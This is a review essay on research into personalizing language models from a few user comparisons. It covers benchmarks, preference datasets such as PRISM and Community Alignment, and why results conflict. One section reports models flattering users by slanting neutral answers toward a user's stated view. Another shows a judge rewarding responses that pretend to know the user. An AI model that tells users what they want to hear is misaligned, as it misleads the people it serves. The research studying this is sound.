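Learners make similar guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes how language models fabricate details about users. It gives a model three of the 15 attributes in a person's profile, typically their occupation and one or two hobbies, so anything the model assumes about the other 12 goes beyond the evidence.

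### A random table of preferences

Making simulated users' preferences arbitrary stops stereotypes from helping to predict them. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) does this with a benchmark called Arbitrary Preference Mapping. A hidden random table links ten user traits, such as being enthusiastic or anxious, to ten properties of a response, such as being persuasive or casual. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run and responses that are not casual in another.

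For each user *u*, a list *a_u* has the entry +1 for a trait the user shows, −1 for one whose opposite they show, and 0 for the rest. In the main tests, each user has just one nonzero entry. Multiplying by the table *C* gives the user's preferences, and the reward for a response *y* is the sum of a judge's scores on each property, *J_j(y)*, weighted by those preferences:

$$p_u = C\,a_u, \qquad r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\,J_j(y)$$

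A language model rewrites ordinary requests in the user's style. The system reads two of these rewritten requests, but not the user's traits or preferences, and then answers a new one.

Spohn and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the user scores zero on average. Let *y*₀ be its response. If the random table is independent of the user, the request and the response, the expected reward is

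$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i}\mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}[a_{u,i}\,J_j(y_0)] = 0$$

because each entry of the table is as likely to be positive as negative, and so averages zero. The judge can be as biased as it likes. Suppose it rates every response 9 out of 10 for persuasiveness. A given user wants persuasion under half of the tables and dislikes it under the other half, so the inflated scores cancel. A similar argument shows that, apart from ties, one system that ignores the user beats another exactly half the time.

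An ordinary judge lacks this protection. Spohn and colleagues told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about a user. Over 100 requests, a judge's average personalization rating rose from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10, while its overall quality rating fell from 8.1 to 6.5. When the judge checked the responses against a randomly chosen list of user traits, the personalization rating still rose, from 4.9 to 5.5. When the researchers scored the same responses on separate properties with random signs, the two versions got 5.5 and 5.4, close to the neutral score of 5.5.

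They then tested three ways to personalize:

- Routing uses a small classifier to predict which property the user cares about most and in which direction, then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the prompt.
- Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and shows the model responses they liked and disliked, or a summary of their preferences.
- Soft prompts turn the user's requests into a vector, which the model reads as if it were an extra word.

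The table gives the win–loss ratio, which is the number of users for whom the personalized response scored higher than an ordinary one, divided by the number for whom it scored lower.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval, example responses | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Soft prompt | 1.00 | not tested |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
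| Routing, told the true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

A ratio of 1.79 means that routing won for 64% of users, leaving out ties. Retrieval helped a little with the larger model and not at all with the smaller one, and soft prompts gave no reliable gain. When Spohn and colleagues told the routing method the user's true preference, it won 74% of the time on Qwen, which means that much of the difficulty was in working out what the user wanted. The ratio for ordinary routing rose from 1.79 to 2.21 when it read four requests instead of two.

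Having fewer possible preferences also helped. Ten properties with two directions each give 20 possible preferences, which take 4.3 bits to tell apart. With two properties there are only four, which take two bits, and routing's ratio rose to 4.61.

Routing also changed behaviour unrelated to the users' preferences. Qwen's accuracy fell by 10.5 points on a test of truthfulness and by 14.1 points on a test of age bias.

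This benchmark measures what a system infers from a user's conversation history, not from comparisons, and it needs many training users. For routing, 4,000 simulated training users each scored 20 responses. With only 500 users, the ratio was 1.23. The random table therefore removes pretrained assumptions about who likes what, but the system replaces them with a prior learned from other users. It still relies on pretraining to recognise an enthusiastic request and write a persuasive answer.

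### Nine comparisons added to a shared reward

Other tests do use comparisons. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, build on the low-rank reward models of Bose and Shenfeld and their colleagues. Their method, variational reward factorization, turns each of a user's comparisons into an estimate of where the user lies in a space of tastes, *μ_i*, with a variance, *σ_i*², that shows how uncertain the estimate is. It then combines the estimates, giving the more certain ones more weight:

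$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

For example, if one comparison puts the user at 2 on some scale with a variance of 1, and another puts them at 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.6 with a variance of 0.8.

The same space contains several typical patterns of taste, eight in this test, which the system learns from other users. Each pattern has its own reward function, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of these functions, with more weight on the patterns closest to the user. If the reward difference between two responses varies across patterns, the method moves its prediction toward 50%. An average difference of 2 would normally give a probability of 88%, but with a variance of 4 across patterns, the probability drops to 78%.

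Each simulated user's preferences were a random weighted sum of the scores that ten existing reward models gave to each response. Each request had eight responses. Every comparison set the user's favourite against their least favourite, and users never made mistakes. The system learned from 1,000 users with 45 comparisons each, then received nine comparisons from each of 1,000 new users and predicted nine more. The table shows the results for the group with the most varied tastes.

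| What the prediction used | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|
| A guess | 50% |
| The pretrained model's own probabilities | 58.9% |
| A shared reward learned from other users' comparisons | 90.5% |
| Variational reward factorization with nine of the user's own comparisons | 95.1% |

Most of the gain over the pretrained model came from other users' data. Using the new user's own nine comparisons added 4.6 points and removed about half of the remaining errors. In the group with the most similar tastes, it added only 1.8 points, from 94.6% to 96.4%.

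The shared reward baseline shows how much accuracy the personalized method adds beyond what the population supplies. Some of the 4.6-point gain may not come from the user's answers, because the two systems also differ in design and training. When Lee and colleagues removed a training term that keeps the patterns of taste apart, accuracy fell to 91.4% with the same nine comparisons. The study didn't include a control using another user's answers, which would have isolated the effect of the answers.

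Personalizing predictions from nine comparisons can also make them worse. In the same test, the four other personalized methods were right 81.1% to 89.3% of the time for new users, less often than the shared reward, which ignored the individual.

These simulated users were also easier to learn about than real people. With the settings for the most varied group, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models, and picking one of ten takes only 3.3 bits of information. The method also assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared rewards, which is how the researchers built these users.

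### Eight comparisons from invented people

Singh and colleagues' method, few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), puts a user's comparisons in the prompt of a model trained on many other users. Its largest test used 1,500 simulated users. For each one, a language model expanded a combination of age, gender and location into a description, then used that description to choose between responses on the user's behalf.

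The original descriptions of the simulated users often didn't settle a choice, so the same user might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues therefore had the language model go through a set of pairs. When a description didn't settle a choice, the model picked a response at random and added a line to the description to justify it. This made the answers much more consistent, reducing the average uncertainty about an answer, given the description, from 0.92 bits to 0.19. Each answer could then provide up to 0.81 bits about the user instead of 0.08, so eight answers could provide up to 6.5 bits instead of 0.6. A real person who hasn't thought about a question may answer more like a simulated user with the original description.

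Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks also keep the invented people from being stereotypes, because the picks could in principle produce any pattern of choices. This works in the same way as the random table, but only where the language model classifies the description as insufficient. If the model predicts with high confidence that an elderly woman would want a recipe book, it makes that choice without a random pick.

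The main measure was how often GPT-4o, given the person's description, chose the system's response over that of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B. The test used new people and new questions.

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's comparisons together, none from the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO, one comparison | 65.7% |
| FSPO, two | 69.3% |
| FSPO, four | 72.1% |
| FSPO, eight | 82.6% |

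With eight comparisons from a user, FSPO scored 10.2 points higher than the model trained on everyone's choices, but with four or fewer it did no better. Comparing the two models controls for the general improvement from training on this kind of data. It doesn't fully separate the effect of the user's comparisons from that of the prior, because the study didn't test FSPO with another user's eight comparisons. Shared stereotypes could also have contributed to FSPO's lead, since similar language models generated the users, made their choices and judged the results.

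A second version of FSPO first writes a description of the user from the eight comparisons, then answers using that description. It won 90.3% of the time, nearly as often as the original model did when given the true description (90.9%). Singh and colleagues conclude that this version effectively recovers the true description. But eight answers can distinguish at most 256 people, and there were 1,500. The questions may have supplied some of the missing information, because only people with a certain trait would ask some of them, such as an elderly person's question about retirement.

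The judge may also have rewarded descriptions that were only roughly right. In the study's published example, the true description is of a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures and values long-term financial security. The system's description captured her interest in experiences and other people, but also called her nature-loving and more interested in personal growth than in material wealth. The system's answer began by mentioning her "affinity for human connections, personal growth, and environmental sustainability". Spohn and colleagues' check suggests that a judge may give credit for such wording even when the writer knows nothing about the user.

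### Reversing a stated preference

Researchers can also change one line of a user's profile and see how the model's answers change. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models profiles with ten attributes, including age, occupation, health and a preference stated in words. One invented user strongly preferred scientific realism and dismissed a rival school associated with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. The model then answered a neutral question about how much Feyerabend had influenced modern thought.

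A judge compared each answer with one written without the profile and scored how far it leaned toward the user's view, which the researchers call sycophancy. On a scale where 100 means no leaning, GPT-5.4 scored 76 without a profile and 10 with one. Six human annotators agreed with the judge's sycophancy ratings about 85% of the time on a small sample.

Wang and colleagues then reversed the stated preference in cases where the model had leaned toward the user's view. The answer switched sides in 94.8% of them. The test included only these sycophantic answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often a stated preference changes an answer in general.

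In another test, the researchers took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles led to a sycophantic answer, and for only 5.5%, a quarter or fewer did. The models' general tendency to agree therefore largely explains why answers were slanted, and the stated preference determined the direction. Reversing a preference changes a single bit of the profile, but it reversed the whole assessment, and the model supplied the arguments for either side.

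Even a one-line change to a profile may alter more than the researcher intends. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) formally describes confounding in language-model simulations, where part of the apparent effect of one change is due to something else that changes with it. A line saying that someone likes Feyerabend may also affect what the model infers about their education or politics, and those inferences could cause some of the flip.

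The profiles also affected answers when the user's wishes were unclear. When asked how to earn extra income, models steered users aged 22 or under toward online surveys and other entry-level digital work. They suggested to women handicrafts more often and higher-level career options less often. Age and gender don't show which of these a person would want, so the models were relying on their priors.

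### How to spend a few answers

A sentence can state which feature matters instead of leaving the system to infer it from choices. For example, "keep my emails short, but stay polite" resolves what the five email choices left open. In Singh and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B without special training won 90.9% of the time with the user's full description in its prompt, but only 63.2% with a few of the user's comparisons. Real people have no such complete description to give, however. The test also favored the description, because it had determined the user's choices and the judge read it too.

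Handa and colleagues found that people can also be wrong about their own preferences. A model may rely too heavily on what users say they prefer, as it did when users with strong opinions asked neutral questions.

A person with time for only a few answers might therefore do best to describe what they want in a sentence or two, then use comparisons to test how far that description applies. In the email example, useful pairs would separate brevity from bluntness, or offer a short and a longer letter of condolence. None of these studies tested a description plus comparisons against comparisons alone for the same amount of a person's time. But even a few choices could correct a mistaken description. If someone says they want short emails, they might still pick the longer draft in four out of five well-chosen pairs. If each choice is 70% reliable, those five choices multiply the odds against the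 description by (7/3)³, or about 13.

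## Tests on real people's choices

Two public datasets let researchers test personalized systems on real people's choices, because they record who made each choice.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. The person wrote an opening message, received up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at a time. The higher-rated response in any pair counts as the winner of that comparison.

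Community Alignment is larger and more recent. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had people pick the best of four responses at each turn of a conversation.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |
| Judgements | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median judgements per person | 19 | 67 |
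| Requests that at least ten people judged | none | 2,582 |

Picking one of four responses produces three pairs, since the chosen response beat each of the others. Together the pairs carry at most two bits, because only four picks were possible. Counting pairs therefore overstates how much a person has told the system.

PRISM's participants wrote their own requests, so a difference between two people's choices may reflect only a difference in what they asked. But Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical requests, such as those asking whether God exists, and people still disagreed about the responses.

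### When the candidate responses are alike

A comparison can reveal a difference between two people only if the responses differ in something they disagree about. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference in reward between two responses is

$$r_u(x,A)-r_u(x,B)=\sum_j w_{u,j}\,\big(\phi_j(x,A)-\phi_j(x,B)\big)$$

Suppose one feature is how religious a response is, and two people put opposite weights on it. If both candidate replies to a message about a bereavement are secular, the feature has the same value in each, so its term is zero and the weight doesn't affect the choice. As long as the pairs are like this, the two people can keep making the same choices even though they want very different replies.

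Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, separate from the dataset's annotators. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, each with one ordinary model response and three that the researchers chose to differ in values. Most of the requests concerned two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize security, to self-expression. People's average positions varied widely within every country.

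The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same requests. In English, nearly every model's average score was on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of the human scores fell within the range the models covered. On average, a set of four responses from one model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time.

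If 15% of such sets contain a traditional response, someone who judges five sets has a 44% chance of never seeing one. More random sampling did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values. But when Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in five sets falls to 1%.

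The researchers also tested whether the extra variety helps a system learn. GPT-4o labelled responses to PRISM's requests according to each of the four values, and they trained models on its choices. With ordinary candidates, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value little more often than before. Models trained on varied candidates beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. Putting just ten labelled examples in a prompt also worked better with varied candidates. GPT-4o both chose the winners and scored the results, so the test shows that the varied pairs contained a difference a model could learn, but it does not measure how well a system would learn a real person's mixture of values.

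### How often people repeat their own choices

Even varied candidates reveal little if people choose inconsistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, is one of the few to measure this consistency. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". They could also answer "about the same", so some changes may not have been full reversals.

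We can convert this rate into the reliability used in the counting arguments. If each answer matches a stable preference with probability *p*, and the slips are independent, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 68% corresponds to a reliability of *p* = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Each answer then carries at most 0.28 bits about the preference, so five answers carry at most 1.4 bits and fifty carry at most 14. The two subsets correspond to reliabilities of about 85% and 71%. These figures are rough because they come from only 75 comparisons by ten people, and the true reliability could easily be 70% or 88%.

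People may be more consistent when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Their two overall ratings were the same in 16 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point.

Inconsistent choices make people look more different from one another than they are. If two people had identical tastes and each picked the option they preferred 80% of the time, they would agree on only 68% of comparisons, which is as often as each would repeat their own answers if asked again. Disagreement in a dataset is therefore evidence of individual taste only if people agree with themselves more often than with others. The spread of positions in the survey by Zhang and colleagues may also overstate how much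 people differ, since each person's position was an average over a limited number of choices.

Inconsistency in people's choices also lowers the best possible score on a test. If a person's choices are 80% reliable, even a system that knew everything about that person would predict only 80% of their recorded choices. An accuracy of 67% would then be 13 points below the maximum instead of 33.

### PReF's win over a default response

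The best-known positive result with real people comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' low-rank method, PReF (personalization via reward factorization). PReF selects the pairs that earlier answers have constrained least. It can also have a language model write new pairs that differ along the direction of greatest uncertainty.

PReF learned its base reward functions from 84 users simulated by GPT-4o, each with two traits from a list of seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise, formal or informal, and confident or uncertain. On new simulated users, PReF's responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Singling out one of 84 users takes 6.4 bits, more than five answers can provide but less than ten can, so it makes sense that the win rate rose more between five and ten answers than between ten and twenty. A rival method that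 condenses the answers into a single vector scored 78% after five answers and 80% after both ten and twenty.

Shenfeld and colleagues also report results on PRISM, but GPT-4o made the choices for the participants based on their profiles, because PReF needs several people's judgements of the same pair and PRISM lacks these. For these simulated users, PReF won 76.7% of the time with five answers and 80.2% with ten, while a prompt containing the participant's own written instructions won 61.9%. In the simulations, PReF needed fewer than ten answers to do better than the control, a single reward model trained on everyone's choices. With selected questions, PReF needed 15 answers to reach the performance that took more than 40 answers with random questions.

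The researchers tested PReF with 28 graduate students and postdocs from Harvard and MIT. Each participant saw 30 requests, each with two responses. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to learn the person's weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalized revision. To make the revision, GPT-4o rewrote the default many times with random traits, and PReF picked the version with the highest reward for that person. Participants preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval, 57% to 77%).

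This test can't show how much of the result came from the person's answers, because its only control was the default response. In the UserAlign trial, a random response from the pool beat the default less than half the time, so rewriting alone may not explain a win rate of 67%, but a version that suits most people might. The volunteers were all scientists or engineers at two neighbouring universities, and many may have liked the same concise, confident style. Some preferred the personalized version almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Perhaps the method identified only some people's tastes, or some people liked the common style more than others did.

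### Reward features with consistent users

Barreto and colleagues used stronger controls, but they simulated their users. They compared their reward features with two versions of a standard reward model, one that did not use the new user's answers and one with final weights fitted to those answers. Reward features predicted well after 30 comparisons from a new user, and more comparisons helped only slightly.

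In the same tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted new choices no better than chance when given ten of a user's comparisons in a prompt. The models may have been unable to tell which property mattered, since little in their pretraining would lead them to expect a taste for adverbs.

To come closer to real people, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users, eight in one dataset and ten in another. Each model had been trained on human choices, so it represented the average taste of some group. The researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, then adapted to one held-out model using 50 comparisons. Their method matched or beat both controls in most cases.

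This is good evidence that a few dozen comparisons can improve predictions when users differ and the features represent the difference. But a reward model always gives the same answer to the same pair, and the researchers had removed the pairs with little disagreement. A person who makes the same choice 68% of the time when shown a pair again would provide much less information in 50 comparisons.

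### The error behind LoRe's accuracy

Bose and colleagues' results with LoRe, their low-rank method, seemed to show that even fewer answers from real people were enough. They split 1,286 PRISM participants into two equal groups, learned the shared rewards from the first group and fitted weights for the second. With an average of 3.87 comparisons from each new person, LoRe predicted 71.0% of their other choices. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices predicted 61.0%, and the pretrained reward model they started from 57.3%.

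Another test used summaries of Reddit posts that paid workers had compared. With 50 comparisons from each of 20 new workers, LoRe reached 66.7%, and a single shared reward model reached 64.3%. The shared model was the control in both tests, and neither test used another person's comparisons as a control.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, they found that it mistakenly stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. The model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone, without learning anything about what people liked. The test pairs had the same flaw, so this shortcut worked on them too.

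With the formatting error, accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They also removed 151 turns that had no rejected response and fixed a second error that had made LoRe use an internal part of the network as its reference instead of the network's actual reward.

The LoRe team told them privately that the formatting error had affected the published accuracies. The published figure for PRISM was 71.0%, well below 98%, so it is unclear how much the error affected it. But the result is no longer good evidence that four comparisons from a real person are enough.

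An other-user control, which predicts a person's choices from another participant's comparisons, could have exposed the problem. Its accuracy would have been nearly the same as with the person's own comparisons, because a preference for text without stray brackets is equally useful whichever person's weights the system applies.

### Separating the shared reward from the person

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, reward basis decomposition, to measure how much the per-user term adds. It starts with a pretrained reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which turns each response into 4,096 numbers, *e(x, y)*. The reward for user *u* is

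$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

The columns of *V* are a few shared ways of scoring a response, *w̄* contains the population's weights on them, and *δ_u* is person *u*'s deviation from those weights. Setting every *δ_u* to zero leaves only the shared reward, so the difference in accuracy with and without the deviations measures what they contribute.

The main test used 200 English-speaking participants in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices correctly, and the fitted model did 3.0 points better. Removing every deviation from the shared reward changed this by less than a tenth of a point, so nearly all the gain came from the shared reward. LoRe, with its code corrected, scored 3.2 points below the pretrained model. It fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but predicted only 61% of new ones, which suggests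 that it memorised the training data.

Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty at all, to check whether too strong a penalty had kept the deviations small. The deviations didn't help at any strength. They also found no gain among participants with at least 200 or 250 pairs. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own fitted reward predicted their choices about as well as the fitted reward of another person chosen at random.

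To simulate new users, they then learned the shared reward from 140 people, froze it, and fitted a deviation for each of 60 others. The pretrained model correctly predicted these people's choices on 63.8% of held-out pairs.

| Pairs from the new person | Shared reward only | With the person's deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
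| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The new person's comparisons never improved the average. At five pairs, accuracy fell by 0.012, though the result varied about that much between the three runs. A small loss would be unsurprising, because five pairs can come from as few as two picks, and fitting several weights to so little data mostly fits the noise.

The shared reward was a useful prior, since it improved predictions for people whose choices were not used to fit it. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 participants into two halves and fitted a reward to each, one half's reward predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, almost matching the 67.2% from that half's own reward. But the shared reward did not carry over between datasets. The reward learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment correctly, below the pretrained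 model's 63.6%. The preferences that participants share may depend on the requests, responses and people in the dataset.

### Preferences planted for the method to find

A method that finds no individual preferences may be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on 60 simulated users who liked some qualities of a response and disliked others. All of the users judged the same pool of responses, and two users had opposite preferences on 37% of the pairs. A single reward for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own fitted reward predicted 91%. A user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, averaged over four runs.

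The second check used real responses from PRISM, with 15 pairs per person, about as many as in the real data. The researchers divided the participants into two groups and altered the numbers describing each pair so that the groups had opposite preferences along one direction. The added difference was half the size of the typical difference between two responses. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, and a person's own reward was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for the shared one.

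The method can therefore find a strong individual preference in 15 pairs. But the second check was easy, because telling two groups apart takes only one bit. Real tastes could be weaker or more varied, and Eldagla and colleagues say their checks don't rule this out. Even in the test with invented users, the method matched only about half of the users to the right set of preferences.

In both checks, the researchers defined the planted preferences using the same 4,096 numbers that the method takes as input. Success shows that the method can find preferences those numbers represent, but people may differ in ways the numbers don't represent. The pretrained reward model learned its features from pooled choices, and Barreto and colleagues found that pooled features could not capture the differences between their simulated users. Eldagla and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed, whereas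 Barreto and colleagues trained the network on choices labelled by user. This difference could explain part of the conflict. Researchers could test that by using several base networks on the same real choices.

### Why the results conflict

The positive and negative results come from different comparisons. PReF's trial tested whether people preferred a chosen response to a default one, and a good shared reward could produce that preference without using the person's answers. Eldagla and colleagues compared a person's own reward with the shared one, and their result favours the shared reward as the explanation for gains of the kind they measured. Their shared reward beat the pretrained model by three points, a gain that anyone comparing only those two might have credited to personalization.

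However, the pairs in their test were not chosen to reveal anything about the individual. PReF could select questions about the traits for which its estimates were least certain, and it could generate pairs that differed sharply in those traits. If one selected question gives as much information as about 2.7 random ones, as in the simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, 200 unselected pairs should be as informative as about 75 selected ones. People with that many pairs still showed no gain, which makes it less likely that poor selection alone explains the null result. But the ratio applies only if ordinary pairs contain some of the relevant differences. If they contain almost none, a few pairs written to include those differences might help where adding more ordinary pairs would not.

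Similarity among the candidate responses is a better explanation for the result on PRISM than for the result on Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues had a model write varied responses for the first turn of every Community Alignment conversation. The deviations added nothing there either. Noise could have hidden a weak effect in both datasets. In the tests with reward models as users, every user answered consistently and personal weights helped, which supports this possibility.

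Earlier evidence from real annotators suggests the effect is small but perhaps not zero. In the study by He and colleagues, using an annotator's own judgements as examples improved predictions of helpfulness by only 1.4 points compared with using no examples.

A person's comparisons may also be a poor source of information compared with other records of what they have done or written. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, trained a small network to choose among a model's responses using a profile drawn from the user's history. On a dataset of personalized recommendations, the network used no labelled comparisons but matched methods that fit each user's reward to them, including PReF and LoRe. A page of someone's writing contains far more than fifty bits, though much of that information may be unrelated to what they want from an assistant.

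A small change to PReF's trial would separate the explanations. After 15 selected questions, each participant would compare the response chosen with their own weights against one chosen from the same pool with another participant's weights. Both responses would be revisions and both would benefit from appealing to common tastes, so only the participant's own answers could push the win rate reliably above 50%. If participants varied as much as Shenfeld and colleagues' did, 28 would be just enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from chance, and about 100 would be enough for 55%.
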